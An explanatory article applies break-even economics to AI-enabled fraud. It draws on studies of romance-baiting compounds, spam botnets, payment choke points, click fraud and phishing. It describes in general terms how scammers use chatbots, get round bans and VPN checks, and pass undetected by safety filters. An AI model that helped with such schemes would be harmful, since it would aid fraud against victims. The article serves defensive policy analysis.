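# Raising the cost per attempt of AI-enabled fraud: what break-even analysis of attackers predicts

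## How a fraud attempt makes money and where a model provider can add cost

Online fraudsters try to deceive many people into paying them. Only a few pay, and their money has to cover the cost of approaching everyone. Fraudsters now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write and translate their messages. Many of these models run on computers controlled by the company that offers them (the provider), and customers use them through an account. The provider can refuse requests that look criminal and close the accounts behind them. It can also make misuse more expensive through its prices, rate limits (caps on how much one account may do in a given time) and identity checks before an account opens.

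Whether raising the cost of an attempt stops any fraud depends on how much the fraudster earns from it. An attempt here means one approach to one potential victim, by email, call or conversation. Researchers measured the revenue from email spam and did this kind of break-even calculation well before language models existed.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime and $20.877 billion in losses, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounts for $17.7 billion of those losses. The costliest crime types were investment fraud, at $8.6 billion, and business email compromise, at $3 billion, in which criminals take over or imitate a company's email to redirect a payment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for the same year, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to FTC testimony to Congress.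 The FTC calls that loss figure the highest on record. The two agencies' totals can't be added together, because the FTC's database also includes reports from other government agencies. Both totals are too low because many victims never report, and neither isolates the part AI played. The FBI labels 22,364 complaints, with $893 million in losses, as "AI related", but the label means only that the complaint mentions AI. The FBI acknowledges that this misses victims who didn't suspect AI was involved. The label presumably also includes some people who bought into a fictitious AI trading scheme run without AI.

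### One fraud from start to finish

Romance-baiting is a useful case because it is long, lucrative and conducted almost entirely by text. The fraudster befriends or courts a stranger over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Organised groups run much of it from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking survivors, and five victims of the fraud.

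The work begins with finding targets. Workers open social media and dating accounts with bought identities, which cost $70 to $100 per profile, and use them to send large numbers of casual openers, such as a text supposedly sent to a wrong number. They ask anyone who answers about their job, city, family and investment experience. They drop people who are poor, sceptical or slow to reply, because the next stage is expensive and the group wants to reserve it for people likely to pay. A language model can write the openers and make each one different, but it can't supply the phone numbers or profiles needed to send them.

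The conversation takes up most of the labour. For weeks or months, a worker sends daily messages in the voice of an invented person, often someone attractive, self-made and knowledgeable about investing. Much of the dialogue is scripted, and one survivor described copying and pasting it. In a Myanmar division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and conversation. Language models do this work well. All 34 insiders whom the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish tone, translate and draft replies from the chat history. They had heard of groups automating the first contact, but not of any that had automated the whole conversation.

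To find out whether a model could do that, the same researchers had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one a person and one a language model posing as a person. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% of the volunteers (ten people) complied with the model's request and 18% (four people) with the human's. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and a practised fraudster would probably have done better. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the conversation still needs a human.

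Once the victim trusts the invented friend, the worker hands the conversation to a senior colleague, who takes the payment through a fake trading platform. One survivor had heard that a copy of such a platform, including source code, costs a little over $200. The victim sees early gains and can often withdraw a little real money, which makes a larger deposit feel safe. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, the group invents taxes and fees until the victim runs out of money or patience. The group then launders the money through long chains of transactions.

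OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to produce forged passports, legal notices and a picture of a trading interface. But generated text can't replace the wallets and bank accounts that scammers use to move the money. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that the closing pitch was too valuable to risk on automation. That judgement is more about risk than about what models can do, and it could change.

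### When an attempt pays

An attempt pays when the conversion rate times the revenue per victim exceeds the cost per attempt. The conversion rate is the share of attempts that end in money for the attacker. The cost per attempt is everything the attacker spends on one approach: model use, accounts, delivery and human time. With *p* for the conversion rate, *R* for revenue per victim and *C* for cost per attempt, the condition is

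*p* × *R* > *C*.

The left-hand side, *p* × *R*, is the break-even threshold, the highest cost per attempt the attacker can bear without losing money. The margin is this threshold minus the current cost, or *p* × *R* − *C*. If a provider adds a charge *t* to every attempt, the attacker loses money once *t* exceeds the margin.

In a hypothetical fraud, one message in 2,000 finds a victim and each victim loses $400, so the expected revenue is 20 cents per attempt. The attacker spends 5 cents per attempt on accounts and delivery and 1 cent on the model. One recipient in 100 replies, and handling each reply costs $6 in labor, which adds an average of 6 cents per attempt. The total cost is therefore 12 cents per attempt, leaving an expected profit of 8 cents.

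| Charge per attempt | Cost per attempt | Margin | Result over 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12 cents | 8 cents | $800 profit |
| 5 cents | 17 cents | 3 cents | $300 profit |
| 8 cents | 20 cents | nil | break-even |
| 10 cents | 22 cents | −2 cents | $200 loss |

Ten cents has this large an effect because the attacker pays it on the 1,999 failures as well as on the one success. The charge comes to $200 per victim, half the takings. In general, a charge of *t* per attempt adds *t*/*p* to the cost of each victim, where *p* is the success rate, so a small charge takes the largest share of the takings from frauds that rarely succeed and bring in little when they do.

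Romance-baiting is at the other end of the range. The FBI received 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud for 2025, with losses of $7.2 billion, or about $117,000 per complaint. People who lose more are more likely to complain, so the true average is presumably lower. But if that average were right and only one approach in 10,000 succeeded, expected revenue would still be nearly $12 per attempt, and a charge of ten cents would make little difference.

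An attacker gives up before the margin reaches zero if the same effort would earn more elsewhere. The economist Gary Becker founded the modern treatment of crime as a choice between returns in a 1968 essay. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. On this view, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. In the example above, an attacker who could earn 5 cents elsewhere for the effort of one attempt would quit at a charge of just over 3 cents, well before the fraud made a loss. The first to quit would be marginal attackers, who earn barely more from fraud than from the next best use of their time and money. In a compound, the model applies to the bosses, because trafficked workers have no better-paid alternative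 to weigh.

### How providers sell access

Software developers send text to a model and receive text back through an application programming interface (API). Providers bill them by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges one rate for input tokens and a higher rate for output tokens, with a discount for input the system has recently processed. Rates vary widely between models. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and the small GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents and 50 cents. Anthropic charges the same $10 and $50 for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has limited availability, and half that for work that customers submit in batches.

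At those rates, a 100-word fraudulent message written from instructions of about 300 tokens costs roughly one cent on Astra and a hundredth of a cent on Luna. The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length, because the program normally resends the earlier messages to the model for each new reply.

Most people pay a flat monthly subscription for AI models or use a free tier with lower usage limits, so they never see a token price. API prices can change without subscription prices changing. When OpenAI cut the API price of its GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%, Outlook Business reported, its subscription prices stayed the same. For a subscriber, one more message costs nothing until the account reaches its limit. The compound workers in the study by Gressel and colleagues mostly pasted text into consumer accounts, and their groups had only begun to try the API. A higher token price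 would therefore not have affected most of them, but a tighter usage limit or a stricter check when an account opens would have.

### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider sees its accounts, how much each one uses and what passes through them. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI could read translated conversations with targets, records of workers' debts and fines, and job advertisements for new staff. But its investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and it could not estimate the losses. It judged from the fraudsters' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. In some messages, the fraudsters mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

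Reading the text does not always reveal the fraud either. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used safety filters, the filters flagged none of them. The messages look like ordinary sympathetic small talk until somebody asks for money, and by then the conversation may have moved elsewhere. Thirty of the 34 insiders said that workers reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which disguises where a user is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people OpenAI bans increasingly appear to use several companies' models, in which case each company sees only part of the operation.

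A provider has little of the information it needs to apply the break-even condition. It knows what it charges for model use, which is one component of *C*, but not what the attacker pays for profiles, phone numbers and staff, and it can at best guess at *p* and *R*. It also can't count attempts reliably, because one request may translate a message for a single target or draft an opener that goes to thousands.

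### Deterrence and displacement

If a provider raises its prices and fraud disappears from its service, either the total number of attempts has fallen (deterrence) or the attempts have moved to another service, country or method without the total falling (displacement). Only deterrence spares any victims, and a provider can't tell the two apart by looking at its own service alone.

Which of these happens depends on what the attacker can use instead of the provider's model. Substitutes include another provider's model, stolen access to somebody else's account, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's permission. If the best substitute in the invented fraud above brings the cost per attempt to 15 cents, with the same conversion rate, the attacker will accept a charge of up to 3 cents, the gap between 12 and 15, and will switch if the charge is higher. A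 10-cent charge, which appeared to stop the fraud in the table, therefore costs this attacker only 3 cents and leaves a margin of 5 cents per attempt. The fraud would stop only if the cost per attempt with the substitute also exceeded the 20-cent threshold.

Fraudsters can also use human labour instead of AI, and for long conversations it was recently cheaper. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers still cost less than API use. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the researchers expected API costs to keep falling. If they do, a charge that keeps up the price of automated conversation would protect some victims only in comparison with letting automation get cheaper, and it would also preserve some of the demand for forced labour.

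OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that scam centres very often respond to a ban by trying to start again with some of their behaviour changed. For these large operations, a ban is a business cost, and they will keep paying it as long as their margin covers a new set of accounts.

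## What spam earned and what it cost to send

Judging whether a fraud would survive a higher cost per attempt requires knowing what an attempt earns, and outsiders rarely know this. Email spam is the best-documented exception, because in 2008 computer scientists counted the sales from a campaign that criminals were running. The emails advertised pills, so this was illicit retail more than fraud, but the same arithmetic applies, with each email as one attempt.

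### Counting sales from inside a botnet

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) point out in *Spamalytics* that an outsider can estimate two of the three quantities in the break-even condition. Spam senders quote prices for delivery, and online shops offer their advertisers a known commission on each sale. The conversion rate is harder to estimate because it depends on what hundreds of millions of people do with their mail. Sending spam and counting the buyers would raise legal and ethical problems, so the researchers instead diverted part of an existing campaign.

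The campaign ran on Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that its operators control remotely). Some of the infected computers, called proxies, passed orders from a few master servers to others, called workers, which sent the email. Each order contained a message template, a list of addresses, and lists of words and links to fill the gaps in the template, so every email was slightly different.

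The researchers infected eight of their own machines with Storm and let the botnet use them as proxies. They then changed the spam instructions passing through these machines, replacing links to the spammers' pharmacy with links to a close copy they had built. Visitors could browse and fill a basket but got an error page when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. A code in every link helped them discard automated visits by security companies. The botnet would otherwise have sent the same spam through other proxies, so the experiment caused no extra email.

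Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the master servers sent instructions through these proxies to email 347,590,389 addresses about the pharmacy, many of them more than once.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails ordered | Survived from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails ordered | 347,590,389 | 100% | |
| Accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | 23.8% | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% | 1 in 7,900 |
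| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% | 1 in 376 |

Three quarters of the emails never got past the recipient's mail server, because the address was dead or the server refused mail from a blacklisted computer. Nearly all the rest were filtered as spam or ignored. One email in 12.4 million led to a sale. A speculative estimate in an earlier model of the business was that spam would be profitable at one response per million, about twelve times Storm's rate.

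The same experiment covered two campaigns that sold nothing. They offered a fake electronic postcard, and anyone who ran the download would have added their computer to the botnet. The researchers substituted a harmless program, which ran on one computer for every 265,000 emails in one campaign and one for every 178,000 in the other, 45 to 70 times the rate of pill sales. The sender and delivery method were the same, so the difference presumably comes from what the emails asked people to do, which makes a conversion rate measured on one scheme a poor guide to another.

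### About eight dollars per million

The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88, or nearly $98 each. Dividing that total by 347.6 million emails gives $7.86 per million, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. This is *p* × *R*, the break-even threshold for the pharmacy and its advertiser together.

A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email, or $10 per million, would have exceeded the revenue. It comes to $124 for each $98 sale. If mail servers charged only for the email they accepted, the charge would have to be more than three times as high to exceed the revenue, which was $33 per million accepted. That is still a very small sum, far below the roughly $100 per million it would cost to write each message separately, even with the small GPT-6 Luna. A business like Storm's could afford a model to write its templates but not its individual emails.

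Storm's spam probably advertised for an affiliate program, a business that runs the online shop, takes the payments, ships the goods and pays advertisers a commission of 40 to 50%. At 50%, the sender would have kept about $3.90 of the $7.86 earned per million emails. Kanich and colleagues cite a market price of just under $80 for delivering a million emails. Anyone who had bought this campaign at that price would have spent more than $25,000 to earn less than $1,400. Delivery would have had to be about 20 times cheaper for the sender to break even.

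By 2012 the price of sending spam was lower, but still too high for a campaign like Storm's. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) put it at $20 to $50 per million messages, five to thirteen times the commission Storm would have earned. The press summary *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million a Year* quotes this price from the paper's conclusion.

Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the botnet's operators were advertising for themselves, so they never paid the market price. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. The pharmacy emails went to nearly the same mix of email domains as the postcard emails, which only the operators had reason to send. Both campaigns also used addresses that Storm had copied from the hard drives of infected computers. The smaller campaigns on Storm, which may have been paid work for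 outside customers, showed neither pattern.

If Storm's owners were also the advertisers, their main cost was the labour of building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guess took two or three good programmers. The eight proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign's revenue was about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on days when it was active. A full year at the active rate would bring in $3.5 million, of which the sender would keep half. This would pay for a few programmers, but it is far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that a security specialist at IBM had attributed to Storm.

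One difficulty with this explanation is that an owner who could rent out the botnet at $80 per million emails loses that income by sending emails for their own shop, and on Becker's reasoning the lost rent is a cost like any other. Advertising pills for $3.90 per million makes sense only if too few customers would pay $80. The researchers conclude roughly the same, that the market for hired spam was too small or too inefficient to produce a competitive price. If so, the $80 was closer to an asking price than to the cost of sending another million emails.

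The cost in the break-even condition is what the attacker gives up to make one more attempt, which can be far below the list price. Some charges also fall on people other than the attacker. Computational postage, for example, would require the sender to spend a little processor time on each email, but a spammer with a botnet would use the victims' processors.

### How far the figure can be trusted

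With only 28 sales, the true average could lie anywhere between about 19 and 40, which corresponds to $5 to $11 per million emails. The researchers also could not tell whether the buyers' cards would have worked, so actual revenue may have been lower. They missed repeat orders, which would have raised it. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites earlier work in which repeat orders made up as much as 30% of sales at such pharmacies. At that share, revenue rises to about $11 per million emails, and a charge of a thousandth of a cent per email takes nearly all of it instead of exceeding it. None of these corrections raises revenue to a market price of $20 per million, let alone $80.

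Filtering matters more, and the researchers measured it by adding their own test accounts to the address lists. No pharmacy emails reached a Hotmail inbox, and about one in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department let through about one in 760. Responses per email were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States, a difference the researchers attributed mainly to the quality of filters and the wariness of users. The $7.86 is what a million emails earned against the defences of 2008, and a sender who got twice as many past the filters could have paid roughly twice the charge.

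This was one product on one botnet, and Kanich and colleagues "caution strongly" against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions elsewhere. Their later work shows that the yield per email is a poor guide to the size of the trade. *Show Me the Money* (Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) used the fact that many shops number their orders consecutively, so two test purchases are enough to estimate how many orders came in between. It estimated that seven pharmacy programs together received more than 82,000 orders a month and three sellers of counterfeit software more than 37,000. These figures are upper limits on paid orders, because the shops assign a number before the card payment clears. Revenue could still be well over $1 million a month for a single program. Such programs also drew customers through search engines and other advertising, so the orders can't be converted into a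 yield per email.

### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley estimate that spam brought its senders and merchants about $200 million a year in revenue and cost everybody else almost $20 billion, a ratio of 100 to 1. A passage from their paper quoted in the New Statesman lists the costs: time spent sorting through junk, real messages lost in the junk folder, filtering services, and mail servers with more than five times the capacity they would otherwise need. Email recipients directly bear $14 billion to $18 billion of the total.

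These numbers are rough. Versions of the paper differ on whether the $20 billion covers the United States or the world. *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (Digitopoly, 2012), by an economist who discussed the work at a conference, puts the revenue at about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to 67. Either ratio is far higher than the one Rao and Reiley calculate for driving a car, or even for stealing one.

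The ratio helps determine how much inconvenience to honest senders would be worth accepting to stop spammers. It doesn't affect whether spam is profitable, since spammers don't bear the harm. Fraud differs because the attacker's revenue is itself part of the victims' loss, so stopping a fraud that takes in $1 million saves its victims at least that much, before counting the wasted time.

Rao and Reiley also compare the conversion rates that spam and other kinds of advertising need to break even. The prices above are enough to reproduce the comparison, assuming a profit of $50 per sale, about what Storm's commission would have been. Kanich and colleagues put the cost of postal advertising at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters.

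| Medium | Price per million messages | Sales needed per million |
|---|---|---|
| Postal advertising | $250,000 to $1,000,000 | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| Hired spam, 2008 | just under $80 | about 1.6 |
| Hired spam, 2012 | $20 to $50 | 0.4 to 1 |

Storm's spam produced 0.08 sales per million emails. At that rate, advertising by post would cost at least $3 million per customer, which is why nobody advertises by letter to people who are almost certain not to buy. Email removed that deterrent, and a small charge per email would restore some of it.

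The paper's press summary gives a seemingly different figure, that spam pays if one person in 25,000 buys. This must refer to people who each receive many emails. At $50 per sale, one buyer in 25,000 brings in a fifth of a cent per person, enough to send each person 40 to 100 emails at the 2012 price.

Rao and Reiley discuss the attention bond, a proposal under which a sender would pay the recipient perhaps five cents for reading an unsolicited email. That is more than 6,000 times what Storm earned per email. If anyone could collect the payment, bulk spam would end at once, along with a good deal of legitimate mail. But Rao and Reiley warn that proposals of this kind may assume that spammers can't adapt.

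When mail servers began to block known spam computers, spammers moved to botnets, which send from many ordinary addresses. When filters learned to recognise standard texts, spammers varied every message and sent more of them. Rao and Reiley describe how an industry of separate merchants, botnet operators and advertisers replaced independent spammers who ran their own online stores. Rao and Reiley would rather raise costs at the choke points of that industry, for instance through legal action against payment processing. At $20 to $50 per million messages, they think this could make many campaigns unprofitable.

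### From the email to the bank

Specialisation creates choke points because each business depends on the others. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes internet crime as a loose federation of specialists who sell one another parts. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the route from spam email to delivery of the goods to find where spam was most dependent.

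The route from a spam email to a delivered product can be long. On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra, with a link to a domain registered nine days earlier with a Russian registrar. A computer in China looked up the domain's address, and one in Brazil displayed the shop, which belonged to a Russian affiliate program. The payment page came from a computer in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the card payment, and a supplier in Chennai, India, sent the tablets, which arrived ten days later.

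The researchers collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, visited sites that covered 98% of them, and sorted the shops for pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and software into 45 affiliate programs and brands. They then tried to buy something from each major program. Of 120 attempts, 76 got as far as a card authorisation, and the card issuer identified the merchants' banks, of which there were only 13. Three of these banks served more than 95% of the goods advertised, weighted by the volume of spam. The researchers could not see how much each shop sold, so this figure is a share of advertising.

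Almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains came from a single registrar, but that registrar would be a choke point only if spammers could not quickly switch to another.

| Step | Concentration | Possible replacements | Cost of replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | one registrar, almost 40% | about 900 accredited registrars | under $1 in bulk, within minutes |
| Web hosting | one company, just over 10% of web servers | thousands of hosts, millions of infected computers | from $30 a month |
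| Card payment | three banks, over 95% | few banks willing to take the risk | days or weeks, and money the old bank withholds |

McCoy and colleagues explain that banks that accept high-risk merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and a merchant who breaks the rules can lose all the withheld money. Levchenko and colleagues looked for a payment company that would open an account in less than five days and found none. They kept placing orders for four months after the main study, and in that time many programs changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

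### Why a scarce step is different

As with language models, a supplier that raises its price can increase an attacker's cost by at most the extra price of the next-best substitute plus the cost of switching. For steps with many suppliers, the substitute's price is almost the same and switching costs about a dollar, spread over a great many emails, so a single supplier can add almost nothing. A supplier can add more where there are few alternatives, because the next-best one is much more expensive or takes weeks to find.

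An illustrative pharmacy sells $1 million a month and uses 1,000 new domains a month at $1 each. If its registrar raises the price to $10, the pharmacy switches to another. If every registrar does, the pharmacy pays $10,000 a month, or 1% of its sales. But three weeks without a bank would cost it $700,000 in sales, and it may also forfeit $300,000 to $600,000 that its old bank was holding.

A charge at a step where supply is plentiful can also work if every supplier imposes it and the attacker has to pay it often enough. Each Storm sale took 12.4 million emails but very few domains, so a charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have wiped out Storm's revenue. A model provider that raises its price alone is in the same position as the single registrar, unless its model is much better or cheaper for fraud than the alternatives. It may have more influence over the supply of its own accounts.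 Google (2015) reports that the company made Google accounts 30 to 40% more expensive on the black market by studying how criminals registered them in bulk.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spam shops. A handful of test purchases would identify a shop's new bank faster than the shop could find another. Something close to a trial began in late 2011, when brand owners started buying counterfeit goods from such shops and reporting the receiving accounts to Visa and Mastercard, which could fine the banks. McCoy and colleagues had been placing orders with 40 affiliate programs over two years, so they could see what happened to the accounts.

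When an account went out of use after drawing complaints, the next successful order went through a different bank 69% of the time, compared with 46% when there had been no complaint. The share of accounts with no further successful order differed little, at 21% after complaints and 18% without. These figures, which combine pharmacies and software sellers, show shops changing banks more than closing. Moving was expensive, though, because the money left behind could exceed $1 million.

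Software sellers fared much worse than pharmacies. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, 6 had no successor, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. The numbers are small, but posts on the sellers' own forums support them. One participant wrote that all the affiliate programs for counterfeit software had closed. A large software manufacturer had pursued every program and every new account, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble within weeks. Two programs kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products and selling only other companies' software.

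The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and most found ways to carry on. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic equivalents to give brand owners less to complain about. Many disguised their payments as purchases of cosmetics or groceries. About 90% of pharmacy payments carried the right category code in 2010, but about 70% carried a wrong one in the last two months of the study. Others tried to keep investigators out by demanding identity documents or a prescription from new customers, which also put off real buyers. An advertiser for one program that asked for photo identification reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. In such cases, the pressure on the banks both raised the cost and lowered the conversion rate.

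## Click fraud and underground markets: who keeps the margin

Storm's pharmacy spam earned so little per email because almost nobody bought anything. Click fraud doesn't depend on persuading anyone to buy, because the criminal arranges false clicks on online advertisements and collects a share of what the advertiser pays for them.

### Clicks that nobody meant to make

Advertisers on search engines usually pay only when someone clicks. Search engines also place these ads on other websites and share the revenue with the sites' owners, called publishers. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave et al., 2014) puts the usual split at 30% for the search engine and 70% for the publisher. A publisher may pass the ads on to smaller publishers for a cut of the revenue, and they may pass them on again. The researchers found chains of up to 13 sites. The search engine often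 doesn't know who is at the end of the chain, and everyone in the chain earns more when there are more clicks, so nobody in it has much reason to ask where the clicks come from.

ZeroAccess was a botnet of about 1.9 million infected computers in August 2013. On each one, a program opened a hidden browser window, loaded a publisher's page and clicked an ad. When the computer's owner searched for something and clicked a result, another program sent them to an advertiser's site instead. Building the botnet must have cost the criminals something, but each extra click cost them almost nothing because the owner paid for the electricity and the internet connection.

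Advertisers paid 10 to 30 cents for each of these clicks, even after a discount the ad network applies to publishers whose visitors seldom buy. Ten cents is nearly 13,000 times what Storm earned per email. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per attempt would have wiped out Storm's revenue, but it is only one ten-thousandth of the price of a ten-cent click.

On 5 December 2013, Microsoft and Europol seized the servers that sent ZeroAccess its clicking orders. The researchers used the seizure to estimate the botnet's total revenue. One of the largest ad networks gave them hourly click counts for the days around the seizure, broken down by ad unit, which roughly means by seller of traffic. A seller that depended on ZeroAccess should have lost most of its clicks within the hour. But some honest sellers also lost theirs, for instance because an advertiser's budget had run out, so the researchers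 also checked how much of each seller's traffic came from parts of the internet with infected computers. They were confident that 54 ad units depended on ZeroAccess. Together, these units produced more than 100,000 clicks a day.

The researchers extrapolated the rest by doubling the figure, to allow for sellers whose traffic was too small or too mixed to classify, and then multiplying by five, because only 367 of the 1,766 ad clicks they had traced passed through this network. That gives a million clicks a day, worth $100,000 at 10 cents each or $300,000 at 30 cents. The 54 ad units alone come to about $10,000 a day at 10 cents. The security company Sophos had earlier estimated up to $2.7 million a month, about $90,000 a day, so the order of magnitude is probably right for 2013.

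The $100,000 is what advertisers lost. Intermediaries that infected no computers took a share of it, and Pearce and colleagues could not see how much reached the botnet's owners. If the search engine kept 30% and three intermediaries each kept a fifth of what they received, the owners would have got about $36,000.

The operators replaced the seized servers within hours. A day later they stopped all the clicking with an update that contained the words "WHITE FLAG". They started again in March 2014. Nobody outside the group knows why they stopped, but clicks had presumably not become less profitable overnight, so fear of arrest seems likelier than cost.

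### Why easy fraud may pay badly

High returns attract imitators. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, applied this to phishing, in which criminals trick people into typing their passwords into a fake website. Phishing takes little skill, and a newspaper story described one phisher who had bought the necessary software for $60. If phishing paid as well as surgery, more people would take it up until earnings fell.

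New phishers reduce the total amount left to steal as well as each phisher's share. Once a phisher has emptied an account, nobody else can steal from it, and the victim will be more careful with any other accounts. Herley and Florêncio therefore borrowed a model from the economics of fishing, where too many boats leave too few fish to breed.

Let *X* be the money that phishers could steal and *E* their total effort, in hours for example. The pool of money refills at a rate *f*(*X*) as people open accounts and pay in their wages. Phishers take *H* per year, but the pool shrinks by *m* × *H*, where *m* is at least 1 because a victim who loses one dollar may put others out of reach. The takings can continue at the same level only if the pool refills as fast as it drains:

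*f*(*X*) = *m* × *H*.

Without any effort, phishers take nothing. If they phished everybody every day, the pool would be empty and they would again take nothing. Somewhere between these extremes, *H* reaches a peak. Each unit of effort costs *a*, which includes the wages the phisher could have earned elsewhere. Newcomers arrive as long as the average takings exceed this cost, and stop when

*H* / *E* = *a*.

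By then the average phisher earns no more than in an ordinary job. A single boss in control of all phishing would have stopped adding phishers much earlier and kept a large profit.

In the model, free entry makes the conversion rate *p* depend on how many other attackers are active, whereas the break-even condition holds *p* fixed. A charge drives some attackers out, which raises *p* for the rest, so it hurts those who stay less than the break-even calculation implies.

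In an invented example, each phisher takes in $60,000 a year, minus $50 for every phisher at work. Each also has yearly costs of $10,000, including the wages they could have earned elsewhere. Phishers enter until there are 1,000 of them, when each takes in $10,000 and breaks even. A provider of a service they all need then adds a yearly charge.

| Yearly charge per phisher | Phishers | Takings of each | Victims' total losses |
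|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| $5,000 | 900 | $15,000 | $13.5 million |
| $20,000 | 600 | $30,000 | $18 million |
| $40,000 | 200 | $50,000 | $10 million |
| $45,000 | 100 | $55,000 | $5.5 million |

The smallest charge removes a tenth of the phishers and raises the victims' losses by a third, because the remaining phishers find more untouched accounts. Losses fall below their original level only when the charge exceeds $40,000. Equivalently, Herley and Florêncio say that phishers steal less in total as phishing gets easier. They don't recommend making it easier, because they think the damage to people's trust in email and online shopping matters more than the stolen money.

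This perverse effect occurs only if phishers have already passed the peak. In the example, any charge would have reduced losses if their costs had started at $30,000 or more. Herley and Florêncio argue that phishing must be past the peak because entry is cheap and open, and they cite a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails. The survey shows how far the emails reached but not how far phishers had depleted the pool. A charge might therefore raise losses, but this is unproven. It is safer to infer that a charge reduces losses by less than it reduces attempts.

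### How well the premises hold

If free entry has driven returns down to ordinary wages, total takings should be modest. Herley and Florêncio put phishing losses in the United States at $61 million a year. One team recorded how often 436,000 users of a browser toolbar entered their passwords on known phishing sites, and another counted visitors to such sites. The two measurements agree fairly well and suggest that about 0.37% of web users give away a password each year. Herley and Florêncio assume that half of these users, about 305,000 Americans, lose money, and they set each loss at $200, the median in a survey by the research company Gartner. Gartner's estimate of the total was about 50 times higher.

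The median is an odd basis for a total because it ignores the few victims who lose very large sums, and those are the people a skilled group would look for. An estimate that leaves out these losses can't show that they are rare. With the mean from the same survey, $886, the total becomes $270 million. Herley and Florêncio had reason to distrust the mean, because one respondent can distort it. In an FTC survey of identity theft, one person claimed to have lost $485,000, and including that claim would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

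They divide the $61 million among the 113,000 participant names that another team counted on an underground chat channel, which gives about $540 per name. Some participants were surely not phishers, and one person can use several names, so the result is only an illustration.

The model also assumes that people leave when they could earn more elsewhere. Herley and Florêncio admit that some will stay and lose money because they hope for a lucky strike or believe exaggerated reports of easy riches. They compare phishing to a gold rush, and their later paper, *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, gives figures for the Klondike. More than 100,000 people set out, fewer than 4,000 found gold, and only a few hundred of those covered their costs. Prospectors spent an average of $1,000 each, or $100 million in total, and the gold was worth about $50 million.

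Excess profits can last for a time even where entry is open. In the 1620s, English privateers raided French and Spanish ships at returns well above normal, and newcomers took about four years to compete those returns away. Four years is a long time in fraud that depends on new technology, so a group that automates a fraud before its rivals can make large profits even if the theory is right that competition eventually removes them.

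The premise that entry is easy fits today's costliest frauds worst. A scam compound in Southeast Asia needs buildings, guards, staff and ways to launder money, which a newcomer can't buy for $60. Language models do make the written parts of a fraud easier to enter. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley argues that automation lowers returns by letting more people in, since "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs". If so, cheap text generation should lower the earnings of people who only send messages and leave more of the margin with those who control something scarce, such as a way to move the money.

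### Markets full of cheats

Herley and Florêncio's later paper begins with the low prices of stolen card numbers in the chat channels where criminals traded them. Sellers asked between 50 cents and $12 for a number, although the median fraud on a stolen card was about $350. It is hard to see why anyone would sell so cheaply if the numbers were real and easy to use.

One reason is that many of the card numbers weren't real. The channels were full of "rippers", who took payment and delivered nothing or sold the same number several times. Another team had found that 22% of the card numbers posted on one channel failed a simple arithmetic check that every genuine number passes. Some sellers hid code in their phishing kits that sent them a copy of every stolen password.

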